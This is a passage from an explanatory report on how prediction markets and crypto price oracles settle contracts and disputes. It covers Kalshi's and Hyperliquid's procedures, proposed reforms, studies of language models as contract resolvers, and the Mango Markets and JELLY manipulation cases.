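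A better test is whether one person could change the record before the payout without anyone else noticing. A national inflation figure comes from a single agency, but many people there handle and check it. The contract on the junction in Myrnohrad failed this test. A contract on control of the whole town that paid only after two independent maps had agreed for several days would come much closer to passing. Traders would have to wait longer for their money, though, and could no longer bet on individual streets.

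## Kalshi's staff and Hyperliquid's validators as judges

On Polymarket, holders of UMA's token usually decide whether a suspicious map or thermometer reading counts. On Kalshi, the company's own staff decide, applying rules it has filed with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. On Hyperliquid, the validators who run the blockchain have had this role since May 2026.

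### How Kalshi settles a contract

Kalshi runs on company servers rather than a blockchain, so it needs no oracle to release the money. Traders' main protection is that Kalshi must commit in advance to how it will settle each contract. Galaxy, a crypto investment firm, notes that every contract goes through a filing process that covers both the question and how it will be resolved.

Under Kalshi's terms for price-index contracts, a contract pays Yes if the index meets a stated condition, such as being above a certain level, at a stated time. If the data are missing or incomplete at that time, the affected contracts pay No. Contracts must settle by the day after expiration unless the outcome is under review. The default to No spares traders an open-ended wait, but No holders profit whenever the data source fails.

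Kalshi has two procedures for harder cases, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. The board's Outcome Review Committee can make a binding decision. Under Rule 6.3(c), Kalshi can also declare an outcome unresolvable and pay everyone at the last traded price. Kalshi offers no arbitration, independent appeal or ombudsman, so a trader who thinks the staff got it wrong can appeal only to Kalshi.

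### The halftime show

In February 2026 the rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the background of Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show, without a microphone. Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on whether she would perform. The law firm Steptoe puts trading on the question at about $57 million.

Kalshi declared no winner. It paid No holders 74 cents and Yes holders 26 cents, the last prices before it paused trading, CBS News reported. Polymarket's contract appears to have paid Yes in full, since Accrue's *Will Cardi B perform during the Super Bowl LX halftime show?* lists Yes at 100 cents.

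The two venues had defined the word differently. Kalshi's fine print excluded people who only danced in the background, while Polymarket's looser wording could include someone who took part without singing, according to NBC Sports' *Cardi B's appearance at Super Bowl LX halftime roils prediction markets*. The same appearance could therefore correctly settle as No on Kalshi and Yes on Polymarket.

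The part of the gap due to the 74-cent payout came from the judgment of Kalshi's staff, not from the wording. Kalshi's notice to traders called the appearance ambiguous, but it also stated that under the full rules, a celebrity who danced in the background without visibly singing or playing an instrument had not performed. On that reading, No holders should have received a dollar per contract. Someone with 1,000 No contracts got $740 instead of $1,000, and someone with 1,000 Yes contracts got $260 instead of nothing.

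Paying the last price is reasonable when the rules give no answer, because each holder gets roughly what they could have sold for before the pause. But the trading price then sets the payout, and the staff determine which price that is by choosing when to pause. At least one Kalshi trader complained to the CFTC, Cohen (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

### The supreme leader

On February 28, US and Israeli airstrikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Several venues had contracts on whether he would leave office, and Breen, in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, compares what they did:

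| Venue | What the contract asked | How it treated death | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Out of office by a stated date? | As an exception | Last traded price before the death |
| Gemini | Still in office on a stated date? | As leaving office | No |
| PredictIt | Out of office by May 1? | As leaving office | Yes |
| Polymarket | Out of office by February 28? | As leaving office | Went to a dispute over whether credible reports had come in time |

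Gemini is the most useful comparison because the CFTC also regulates its contracts. People who bet on Khamenei's departure on Gemini collected in full, while people who made the same bet on Kalshi did not, because the contracts were worded differently.

Kalshi's staff still had to decide when to pause trading and whether to refund traders. They let trading continue after the first reports of the death, and the professional trader Domer argued that they should have paused sooner and unwound every trade made after the attack. Kalshi then refunded all fees and net losses, which its rules did not require. Suppose a trader had paid $400 for 1,000 Yes contracts and the last price before the death was 30 cents. The trader would get the $400 back, $300 as the payout and $100 as the refund, whereas a Yes result would have paid $1,000. Some traders posted records of losses they said Kalshi had not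 covered, and an employee replied that the refunds appeared as separate credits.

On March 2, Kalshi filed an amendment to Rule 6.3 that adds the exception to its general rulebook and applies it to any contract whose main subject dies. Kalshi can now halt trading if it reasonably believes a death has occurred or is imminent, and the Outcome Review Committee can set a fair value if necessary.

Traders filed a proposed class action, Risch v. KalshiEX, in a federal court in California. Yellow's *Kalshi Faces Class Action Over $54M Khamenei Market* reports their claim that Kalshi did not adequately disclose the exception. Yellow describes the $54 million as money owed, but it is more likely trading volume. Breen reports $21.7 million in volume on one contract alone.

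These plaintiffs have a weaker case on the rules than the traders who sued Polymarket over Strategy's bitcoin sale, because Kalshi filed its exception before the event and Polymarket added its note afterwards. Their complaint about disclosure is more persuasive. According to *Kalshi Refused to Honor Certain Prediction Contracts with 'Death Carveout'*, the contract's title was "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", which does not indicate that death, the most likely way for an elderly leader to leave office, did not count.

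### What US regulators require

Kalshi makes an exception for death so that nobody can call its contract a "death market". The Commodity Exchange Act allows the CFTC to prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, and a contract that pays a dollar if a leader dies could look like a bet on assassination. Polymarket's international platform operates outside the CFTC's oversight, so its wording could let death count.

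Other duties concern settlement directly. In an advisory summarised by the law firm Katten, the CFTC reminded exchanges that they may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and that they must monitor trading in real time. A contract that settles on the reading of one unguarded thermometer fits the listing standard poorly. Core Principle 4 of the act also requires exchanges to prevent manipulation, price distortion and disruption of the cash-settlement process.

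The CFTC relied on that principle in July 2026, when it overruled Kalshi in its *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026). The order concerned cancelled trades, not a disputed outcome. A Michigan court had treated some of Kalshi's contracts as illegal sports betting and told the company to void and refund certain trades by people in the state. Kalshi planned to sell those positions at the market price and cover any shortfall itself. The CFTC suspended the plan and directed Kalshi to fulfil the trades as usual, even though few positions were involved. It reasoned that traders would lose confidence if a court could undo a trade a week or a year later, and that prices would reflect that risk.

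The CFTC also declared that state courts have no power to unwind such trades. That left Kalshi with contradictory instructions from a state judge and a federal regulator. In October the agency proposed writing its claim to "exclusive jurisdiction" over event contracts into its rules, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

A separate rule covers which contracts are against the public interest. The CFTC proposed it in June in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). One factor is market integrity, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig says includes the risk of manipulation, leaks by insiders and "settlement integrity deficits". If the CFTC applies that factor strictly, a weak settlement procedure could count against a contract before anyone trades it. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated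 Activities* (2026) reports that the agency approved the final rule on December 4 but gave no details of the provisions in its announcement.

### Hyperliquid's validators

Hyperliquid has no comparable filing process. Its validators run newsfeed software that publishes contracts automatically. The team's criteria for the validators' votes on listing and settlement include "unambiguous rules, correctness, and subjective quality of the market", according to The Block.

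The system's first contract covered whether the yearly inflation rate would be above, below or exactly 4.3%, according to official statistics. Other early contracts covered the Federal Reserve's June interest-rate decision, the NBA Finals and the football World Cup. Almost anyone could settle these correctly. Galaxy considers the validators well suited to prominent events with clear outcomes and badly suited to obscure or contested ones. A good record on interest rates and football would therefore be weak evidence of how they would handle a dispute like the one over Zelensky's suit.

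Full collateral rules out liquidations here too, but the wrong side can still be paid. Hyperliquid's specification for event contracts doesn't state what majority validators need, so a trader cannot work out how much stake an attacker would have to control. It also gives no penalty for voting for a false result. Without one, the main financial deterrent is that HYPE, the token that validators stake, might fall in price. If votes on events are weighted by stake, as the validators' price reports are, a few validators with large stakes could decide a result. Hyperliquid's validators have already intervened in a crisis, when they overrode the price of a contract on the JELLY token in March 2025.

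Trading in Hyperliquid's event contracts has been small so far, at around $100 million in the first month, less than 1% of the $14.8 billion that Galaxy reports for Kalshi in April. Hyperliquid had a larger share of the narrow market for Bitcoin contracts. On the 25th day, its daily volume there was $2.38 million against Polymarket's $9.46 million, about a fifth of the combined total.

### A stake for outside deployers

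Validators cannot vote on thousands of questions a month. In July, Hyperliquid announced a plan to let outside firms, called deployers, list and settle contracts. The Block's *Hyperliquid's HIP-4 to support permissionless deployment for outcome markets* (2026) reports that validators would then ideally list fewer than ten questions a year of their own.

Validators would approve templates with blanks for the likes of asset, price level and expiry time. A deployer would fill in the blanks, open the contract and later settle it. Pyth Network's *HIP-4 and the Permissionless Era of Outcome Markets* explains that a template also restricts what the contract may mean, so validators can penalise a deployer who fills in the blanks correctly but changes the meaning.

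Each deployer would stake 500,000 HYPE, worth about $30 million at the time, according to The Defiant's *Hyperliquid to Open HIP-4 Prediction Markets Behind 500,000 HYPE Stake*. Validators could vote to take some or all of the stake for a poorly defined contract, a wrong settlement or a failure to settle within a week. The stake stays locked for about six months, and a deployer must settle every open contract before withdrawing it. According to Hyperliquid's instructions for deployers, tokens already staked to list perpetual futures do not count toward this stake.

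This is a far heavier penalty than the 0.1% that UMA takes from voters on the losing side. But one stake would cover up to 100 outcomes. If each had $200,000 in open interest, the total would be $20 million, and a deployer who settled all of them falsely would lose more than they could win. At $500,000 each, the total would be $50 million, and the stake would no longer rule out a profit. Collecting close to that sum would require holding the winning side of nearly every contract, which would be difficult to do unnoticed.

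The penalty would also come too late for the traders. The terms announced in July do not mention reversing a false payout or giving the forfeited tokens to the people who lost money. Deployers could charge fees of up to 50%, so one with busy markets would have a good income to lose, and that may deter cheating more than the stake does.

Hyperliquid called the terms preliminary and planned to start on a test network, where no real money is at risk. Pyth Network, which hopes to sell price data to deployers, writes about a "release" but doesn't say whether it means the test network or the main one, so it is unclear whether outsiders can list contracts that trade for real money yet.

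### The three judges compared

| | UMA's voters | Kalshi's staff | Hyperliquid's validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule them | Polymarket's administrators | The Outcome Review Committee; the CFTC can block emergency rules | Nobody named in the specification |
| What a wrong decision costs them | 0.1% of stake if outvoted, and any fall in UMA's price | Nothing fixed; the company may face refunds, damages and regulatory action | Any fall in HYPE's price |
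| How fast they decide | Usually four to six days for a dispute that reaches a vote | By the day after expiration under the index terms, or longer under review | No stated limit; one week for outside deployers |
| Whom traders have sued | Polymarket and its executives | Kalshi | No known case |

Kalshi is the only one of the three whose costs rise with the harm to traders. A UMA voter's penalty is the same whether the contract was worth $10,000 or $100 million, while Kalshi's refunds after Khamenei's death depended on how much its customers had lost. But Kalshi paid those refunds voluntarily and is not obliged to do so again.

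How quickly a market settles depends mostly on the question. An unchallenged answer may settle faster on UMA than on Kalshi, while a contested one takes days because people need time to argue. Kalshi can end a dispute immediately by paying the last traded price, but its handling of the halftime show market suggests that it may do this even when its own rules point to an answer.

Kalshi is also the easiest to sue, because it is a US company with a federal licence and published rules. The traders who sued in the Strategy case left out the UMA voters, many of whom are anonymous. To sue over a Hyperliquid settlement, a trader would have to find out who operates the validators that voted for it and then persuade a court that those operators owed the trader anything.

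## Two proposed reforms tested on past disputes

UMA voters lose 0.1% of their stake when they back a losing answer, but nothing when they help a false answer win. Liu and colleagues propose that voters put enough at risk to make a false result unprofitable, and lose it if a later review finds that they voted wrongly. Other researchers have tested whether AI language models could resolve contracts cheaply and without a financial interest in the result. Both ideas can be tested on Polymarket's past disputes.

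### How much stake a contract needs

The protocol that Liu and colleagues propose starts like UMA's, with a bonded proposal that anyone can challenge. After a challenge, the software takes the contract's open interest as G, the possible gain from a false result, and sets the stake the contract requires at

r = G/a.

With G = $2.6 million and a = 0.65, UMA's threshold, the requirement is $4 million.

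The software then publishes a reward, and voters choose how much stake to commit. If they commit too little, the contract waits for a later round. Otherwise they check the evidence and vote, and traders get their money as soon as the votes determine an answer. The stake behind that answer stays locked for a further period (48 hours in the simulations). During that time anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can slash the stake of people who voted for a wrong answer. The forfeited stake compensates traders who lost money, but the original payout stands.

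Voters may commit the same stake to several contracts at once, which saves capital but can make an attack profitable. Suppose one voter with $5 million is the only backer of two contracts like the one above. The stake exceeds the $4 million requirement for each contract taken individually, but false results on both would earn the voter $5.2 million, more than the $5 million they could lose.

The protocol therefore admits a set of contracts only if two conditions hold:

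- The total stake committed to each contract, W, is at least r.
- For every voter, the sum of r × w/W across the contracts is no more than the voter's available stake, where w is that voter's commitment to each contract.

The sum in the second condition is the voter's share of all the requirements. The lone voter's share is $4 million for each contract, or $8 million in total, so the protocol would not admit both. If voters with $3 million and $1 million also commit all their stake to both contracts, W rises to $9 million. The largest voter's share falls to 2 × $4 million × 5/9, or about $4.4 million, and both contracts pass. Attackers would then need at least $5.85 million of stake to gain $5.2 million.

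The proof divides an attack's gains among the attackers. They must use at least aW of stake to falsify a contract, so each dollar of stake accounts for at most G/(aW), or r/W, dollars of the gain. This is at most one dollar because W is at least r. A voter who attacks several contracts with the same money could still profit, since the reviewer can take that money only once. The condition on individual voters prevents this by capping each voter's total share of the gains at their stake. No attacker's share can then exceed their loss, so the group cannot profit.

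### What a $1 reward buys

Liu and colleagues propose replacing UMA's uniform penalties with a separate reward pool for each contract. Voters would share each pool in proportion to the stake they commit.

Take the same three voters and a single contract that requires $4 million. Checking costs $1 each for the voters with $5 million and $3 million, and $4 for the voter with $1 million. The software considers voters in order of cost per dollar of stake and adds each one whose share of the pool would cover their cost:

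| Reward pool | Voters who take part | Stake behind the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 | None | $0 |
| $1 | The $5 million voter | $5 million |
| $2.67 | The $5 million and $3 million voters | $8 million |
| $36 | All three | $9 million |

A $1 pool is enough. The largest voter takes all of it and breaks even. The $3 million voter stays out because joining would earn only three-eighths of the pool, or 37.5 cents, for $1 worth of work.

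The reward is low because only one person has to check. If checking cost each voter $1, the contract would need four voters and a $4 pool if every voter had $1 million, but 4,000 voters and a $4,000 pool if every voter had $1,000. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards are small partly because the method can often recruit one or a few large voters. In their model, this is harmless because anyone who pays to check learns the right answer. In practice, a lone voter can misread a rule, and nobody else in the vote would correct the mistake.

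UMA's stake is already concentrated. In the Iran vote, seven voters held about half of the voting power. A rule that selects the cheapest sufficient group would tend to keep picking the same few large holders, and smaller holders would lose money by checking. The large holders would have far more to lose than they do now, but the complaint that a handful of wallets decide everything would become more accurate.

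The formula also has a gap when only one voter takes part. That voter gets the whole pool however much they commit, so the reward gives them no incentive to commit $5 million instead of $5. Paying the reward only when a contract is admitted would fix this, since the voter would have to commit at least $4 million to earn anything.

A fixed pool lets the operator cap spending in advance, and it can be cheaper than a fixed rate per dollar of stake. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a contract needs only $10 of stake. One voter has $100 and a cost of 90 cents, and the other has $1,000 and a cost of $5. The lowest rate that would attract either voter brings in the larger one, and the operator pays $5. A $1 pool can attract the smaller voter alone.

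When several contracts share the same stake, the protocol uses a more cautious rule. It picks enough large voters to cover all the requirements and pays them enough to take part even if everyone else joins and dilutes the reward. For two $4 million contracts, it would rely on the voters with $5 million and $3 million staked and put $3 in each pool.

### The simulation on 3,029 contracts

Liu and colleagues also tested the reward rule on the 3,029 challenged contracts that they had compared with UMA's stake. Voting records do not show what it costs to check an answer, so they simulated those costs 1,000 times for each contract:

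| Average cost of checking | What it represents | Pool sufficient for 99% of admitted contracts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | Checking with AI help | About $20 |
| $1 | Five minutes at $12 an hour | About $120 |
| $4 | Twenty minutes at $12 an hour | About $480 |

A single forfeited $750 bond would cover even the highest of these figures. Some groups of contracts needed larger pools. In the most expensive scenario, a pool of about $435 was enough for 95% of groups, but covering 99% took about $4,009.

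Someone with millions of dollars staked is unlikely to work for $12 an hour. The required pool rises in proportion to the cost of checking. At $200 an hour, 20 minutes of checking costs about $67, and the required pool rises from $480 to about $8,000. That is still small for a contract with millions of dollars at stake, so the conclusion that rewards can be affordable does not depend much on the assumed wage.

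The supply of stake is a more serious limit. No reward could have attracted enough stake for the 24 contracts that required more than all the available UMA stake. At the May 2026 price, 20 million staked UMA could secure a contract with up to about $6.6 million in open interest. Liu and colleagues also applied past UMA stakes to hypothetical contracts. The necessary rewards rose as the dollar value of the stake fell after 2025, and on some dates the stake was too small for a $5 million contract.

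They suggest sending contracts worth more than the total stake directly to the reviewer. That would settle them, but the contracts with the most money at risk would then depend on a trusted judge, which token voting was supposed to avoid.

Open interest can also grow after the requirement has been set. In the dispute over the missile near Beit Shemesh, the money at stake rose from about $200,000 to roughly $7.2 million. If those sums approximate open interest, the requirement would have risen from about $308,000 to $11 million. Unless Polymarket had stopped trading, corrupting the vote could have become profitable before voting ended.

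### Who reviews the voters

The security proof assumes that each contract has one correct answer, that somebody appeals every manipulated result in time, and that the reviewer then identifies the wrong votes. The four disputes of 2025 and 2026 meet these assumptions to different degrees:

| Dispute | Was there one correct answer? | What a later review could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine mineral deal | Yes | Slash the Yes voters and compensate No holders |
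| Zelensky's suit | No | Nothing, without choosing between two reasonable readings |
| Strategy's bitcoin sale | Contested | Slash either side, depending on whether the original rule or Polymarket's note applied |
| Iran peace agreement | No | Nothing, for the same reason as the suit |

The protocol would have helped most in the Ukraine case. The wallet that swung the vote would have risked its whole commitment, and holders of No shares, whom Polymarket refused to refund, would have had a source of compensation. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous contracts from their guarantee and recommend clearer rules instead. The contracts on Iran would be among those excluded.

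The Strategy contract shows how much power the reviewer would have. Liu and colleagues list it among the ambiguous cases, although the written rule favoured Yes. The vote went to No, with 98.6% of the voting power. A reviewer who applied the original rule would have had to slash nearly everyone who voted, leaving little stake to secure the next contract. A reviewer who applied Polymarket's note would have punished the few voters who followed the rule as traders first read it.

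This uncertainty would affect whether people vote. A voter who commits $5 million and sees a one-in-a-million chance of being slashed by mistake faces an average loss of $5, five times the $1 reward in the example. The simulated costs cover only checking and voting, so they leave out both this risk and the cost of locking up stake. At 4% a year, $5 million earns about $1,100 in 48 hours. The real cost would be lower for people who planned to keep their tokens staked anyway, but it could still be many times the reward.

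Leaving the payout in place lets winners spend their money without worrying about having to return it. Compensation for the people who wrongly lost then depends on the value of the forfeited tokens. If the reviewer takes $2.6 million worth of UMA and the scandal halves the token's price, only $1.3 million is left to compensate them, though they get nothing under UMA's present rules.

### Language models on ordinary questions

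The cheapest scenario in the simulation assumes that AI helps voters check the evidence. Tarun Kota of Yale, in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested how well language models do this on their own. He used 1,189 Yes/No questions from Kalshi that closed after April 2025 and treated Kalshi's settlements as the correct answers.

Three models received the same evidence for each question, consisting of up to ten web sources published no later than a day after the resolution date. Two were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The third is GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the results tables, so it is unclear which one Kota tested.

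The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. A majority vote of the three reached 82.9%, and weighting the votes by each model's stated confidence raised this to 83.4%. The improvement over the best single model is only 12 questions and could be chance. Answering No every time would have scored 59%.

Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes. If three models were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right with probability

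0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.914, or about 91%.

The actual result was much lower because the models often failed on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. For example, all three models answered No when asked whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 by the start of 2026. The index had passed that level, as a price feed would have shown immediately. But the ten sources contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models treated the missing data as evidence that the index had not passed it.

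The confidence-weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports, 79.4% of political and 66.1% of cryptocurrency questions.

Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy was only 76.1%, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. The study's counts do not support this explanation. Only 88 answers changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Most of the gap was there before the debate began. When all three models agreed at the outset, they were right 80% of the time in the version with debate and 88% in the version without it. The experiment gives little reason to think that debate helps, but it does not show that debate caused the drop.

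### When a person should decide

Disagreement between models is a useful warning. Kota sorted the results of the simple majority vote by whether the models agreed and how confident they were on average:

| The models' answers | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

Kota proposes settling the first group, 47% of the questions, automatically and sending the rest to people. This would save a lot of work, but 12 of the 563 automatic answers would have been wrong, and neither agreement nor confidence would have flagged them. Kota also chose the high-confidence cut-off using the same questions the study used to measure accuracy, so the rule might do worse on new ones.

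With Polymarket's usual bond and reward, a proposer has to be right 99.7% of the time to break even. An automated proposer that was right 97.9% of the time would lose about $14 per proposal on average if traders challenged every mistake.

The test also leaves out premature answers, although UMA reports that timing accounts for more than 80% of the disputes on its system. Kota's questions had all closed, and the models had to choose Yes or No even when evidence was missing. Kota suggests letting models decline to answer when the evidence is thin, so that a person would decide those questions instead.

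### Matching UMA's verdict

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 resolved Polymarket contracts that traders had disputed. They had each model search the web and answer three times, then compared its majority answer with the official result. DeepSeek V3.1 matched that result in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, GPT-4o in 78.4%, and a version of GPT-4o built for web search in 71.4%.

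These figures measure agreement with the official result, which may itself be wrong. Suppose UMA is right in 90% of disputes and a model agrees with it 90% of the time. The model could be right anywhere from 80% of the time, if every disagreement falls on a case UMA got right, to 100%, if every disagreement falls on one of UMA's mistakes. On the Ukraine contract, a model would have matched the official result by giving the false answer. DeepSeek disagreed with the official result in 27 cases, and reading those contracts carefully would be more informative about its judgment than the 232 matches are.

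The sample may also be easier than it sounds, because Wen and colleagues included any resolved contract with at least one dispute. Many of the 259 probably paid out on an uncontested second proposal, with no vote deciding the payout. The researchers also told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but the models may still have used later reports of the result.

A model trained on UMA's rulings could become very good at predicting UMA's voters and reproduce their mistakes. Oxford Law Blogs makes a similar criticism of Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service that rewards jurors for anticipating the majority.

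Wen and colleagues also had four models predict from a contract's rules whether traders would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. Platforms would therefore need more than model predictions based on the rules to identify which contracts traders will dispute.

### From tests to live contracts

Developers have since released much stronger models than any in these two studies, so the results probably understate what AI could do by late 2026. Better models should misread fewer rules and sources, but they cannot supply evidence that nobody has published or find a single correct answer to the question about Zelensky's suit.

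Earlier tests by oracle companies show a similar divide between easy and hard questions. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a test on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, each from a contract with more than $100,000 in trading. Kota reports that the system was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84.3% of political ones. UMA began running its Optimistic Truth Bot in March 2025. According to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025), the bot was about 95% accurate excluding early and ambiguous cases, and about 78% accurate including them.

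The bot posted its recommendations on the social network X but did not submit them to the blockchain. UMA said its goal was a system in which "AI proposes and humans decide". According to UMA (2025), one part of the software searched for an answer and another checked it. If the evidence was not yet available, the bot could answer "Too Early" and try again five minutes later. It started work only after a person had proposed an answer, so it still relied on people to notice that an event was over.

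The bot also rejects an answer if Polymarket's price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite one. This check catches obvious errors but can give the wrong result in a dispute. When Yes reached 96.5 cents on the contract about Trump's talks with Xi, the bot would have rejected No, the answer that won.

A more ambitious proposal would let an AI model decide the payout. In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by the venture capital firm a16z crypto in January 2026, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall suggests recording the exact model and its instructions on the blockchain when a contract is created. Traders could inspect both before betting, and nobody could change the instructions afterwards. That would have ruled out a note like the one Polymarket added to the Strategy contract. Hall accepts that models make mistakes and that someone could plant false stories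 in their sources, but argues that traders can allow for a model's known tendencies.

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* argues that AI judges would help only if others could reproduce their decisions. Wen and colleagues' results support this concern. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 96% of contracts, but GPT-4o did so on only 64%. If a second run can change who gets paid, traders will argue about which run counts. Fixing the model in advance would also leave a year-long contract relying on a year-old model, which its developer might have withdrawn.

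Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* describes a system under development that would resolve subjective questions using several data providers, AI models and trading data. Polymarket says its second-generation contracts can take results from several reporting programs, so it could add such a system alongside UMA.

One prototype, a 2026 hackathon project listed by Chainlink, would let token holders in UMA's existing vote delegate their votes to a committee of AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The committee would vote when a majority of the models agreed and abstain otherwise. Abstaining on hard questions is sensible, but under UMA's rules it is penalized as much as a wrong vote. If the committee held more than 35% of the stake, no answer could pass when it abstained.

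## Mango Markets and JELLY: contracts priced on thinly traded tokens

Lending platforms and perpetual-futures exchanges have to act within seconds, so their software uses whatever price the oracle supplies, whereas the people or AI models that judge an event contract can take days over the evidence. The oracle price for Bitcoin comes from several large exchanges and is expensive to move. A small token may trade on only a few venues, where a modest purchase can raise the price sharply. A platform that values large positions at that price can lose far more than the buyer spent.

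Two platforms responded to this problem in opposite ways. In October 2022 Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts, accepted an inflated price and let a trader withdraw more than $100 million against it. In March 2025 Hyperliquid's validators rejected a price that was costing the exchange's own vault millions of dollars and substituted a much lower one.

### An accurate report of a distorted market

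Mango's users could trade perpetual futures and borrow one another's deposits. The software used market prices to value each user's collateral and set how much they could borrow. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, Mango's own token. He held MNGO perpetual futures, which gained value as the token rose, and the software accepted them as collateral for about $110 million in crypto. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2026), a theoretical study of price benchmarks, puts the figure at more than $116 million and the amount Eisenberg used to move the price at $10 million.

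All of this can happen even when the oracle works correctly. MNGO did trade at the high price, so an oracle that reported that price would meet the Ethereum guide's standard of correctness.

The trouble arose because the software valued large positions at the latest market price, which may reflect only small trades and is a poor guide to what a large holding would fetch. Suppose a trader has a position that follows the price of 10 million tokens, and the price rises from 10 cents to $1. On paper the position has gained $9 million. If buyers would take only 50,000 tokens at anything near $1, nobody could turn that gain into cash by selling. A lending program that relies on the price may still lend several million dollars against the gain. When the price falls back, the gain disappears, the loan remains unpaid, and the platform's depositors bear the loss.

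A more accurate oracle would not have helped Mango, just as more honest voters would not have helped the Paris temperature contracts, because in both cases the source itself was distorted. But Mango could also have protected itself by limiting how much anyone could borrow against MNGO, whatever the token's price.

Eisenberg later returned $67 million in a settlement with Mango's DAO, the organisation through which token holders governed the platform, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. That was about 60% of the money withdrawn, and he kept $43 million to $49 million, depending on which total is right. Mango's users could not reverse the withdrawals themselves, so they recovered only what he agreed to return. He maintained that he had carried out a "successful and legal trading strategy".

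### What the court decided

The settlement did not stop a criminal case. In 2024 a jury found Eisenberg guilty of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. On May 23, 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions, but for two different reasons:

| Charge | Ruling | Reason | Can prosecutors try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodities fraud | Vacated | Wrong court district | Yes |
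| Commodities market manipulation | Vacated | Wrong court district | Yes |
| Wire fraud | Acquitted | No proof of a false statement that mattered | Only if an appeal succeeds |

Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the Justice Department would have to decide whether to prosecute the two vacated charges again.

The wire fraud charge required prosecutors to show that Eisenberg had deceived Mango. Subramanian acquitted him because he concluded that no rational jury could find him guilty beyond a reasonable doubt on the evidence. Mango had no terms of service, and prosecutors had not shown that it made borrowers promise to repay. In his view, the word "borrow" on the platform's button did not create a duty to repay, and the button could as easily have read "access collateral".

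Prosecutors had also argued that by pressing the button, Eisenberg gave the impression that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian replied that "the platform automatically measured the actual value of his collateral", so Eisenberg had represented nothing untrue. This is hard to accept as economics, because he could not have sold the position for anything like the value the software gave it. But it is a more reasonable account of what he told Mango, since the software calculated the value from the market price and he did not submit a false valuation.

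Because the commodities charges failed for improper venue, the court did not decide whether inflating a thinly traded token to raise an oracle's price is criminal market manipulation. The ruling therefore gives little support to the slogan "code is law", the idea that users may do anything a program allows.

*Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, distinguishes trading on Mango from trading on other platforms. A platform's design can help define what its users may expect of one another, but the court did not treat Mango's design as relevant to whether trading on other platforms was lawful. It judged that trading by its effect on the broader market. Someone who distorts a price on one exchange to profit on another therefore cannot assume that permissive software on the second makes the trades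 on the first lawful.

The decision also depends on Mango's unusual lack of user terms. If a lending platform made users agree to repay their loans or not to manipulate prices, prosecutors could cite that promise. Other judges could disagree regardless, because a trial court's ruling does not bind them.

Prosecutors appealed, as MLex's *US appeals judge's acquittal of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Eisenberg* reported. In a brief filed on December 22, 2025, they argued that borrowing ordinarily implies an intention to repay. They also cited the statement in Mango's user guide that borrowers had to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum health level until they repaid. The guide is their most useful evidence because it describes obligations that the judge said were missing. However, it is weaker evidence than terms that users must accept before trading.

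The brief also disputes the idea that Eisenberg dealt only with a machine. Prosecutors compare Mango's algorithm to the software that banks use to approve loans, and note that people could change or pause the platform, as they did in response to his trades, although he already had the money by then. No decision on the appeal of the May 2025 ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

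### How Hyperliquid's vault inherited a losing position

At Hyperliquid, people intervened while the positions were still open. The token was JELLYJELLY (JELLY), a memecoin (a token that people trade mostly for fun or speculation) with a small total value. Blockworks' *A perp too far* reports that a trader opened an $8 million short position in JELLY perpetual futures, a bet that the price would fall, and then drove the price up. Lim's *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols* dates the episode to March 26, 2025.

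As JELLY rose, the short position lost money until Hyperliquid liquidated it. An exchange closes a short by buying, so it needs someone to sell. When too few traders will take the other side, Hyperliquid passes the position to HLP, a shared vault of users' deposits. In normal conditions the vault can close such positions gradually, and its depositors share the profits from this and its other trading.

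This time the price kept climbing after the vault took over the short. The trader could lose no more than the collateral behind the position, while the vault was exposed to every further rise. At the peak, blockchain observers put the vault's paper loss at more than $10 million. The rival exchanges Binance and OKX listed their own JELLY perpetual futures during the crisis. Blockworks says the listings added to the volatility and may have forced Hyperliquid to act.

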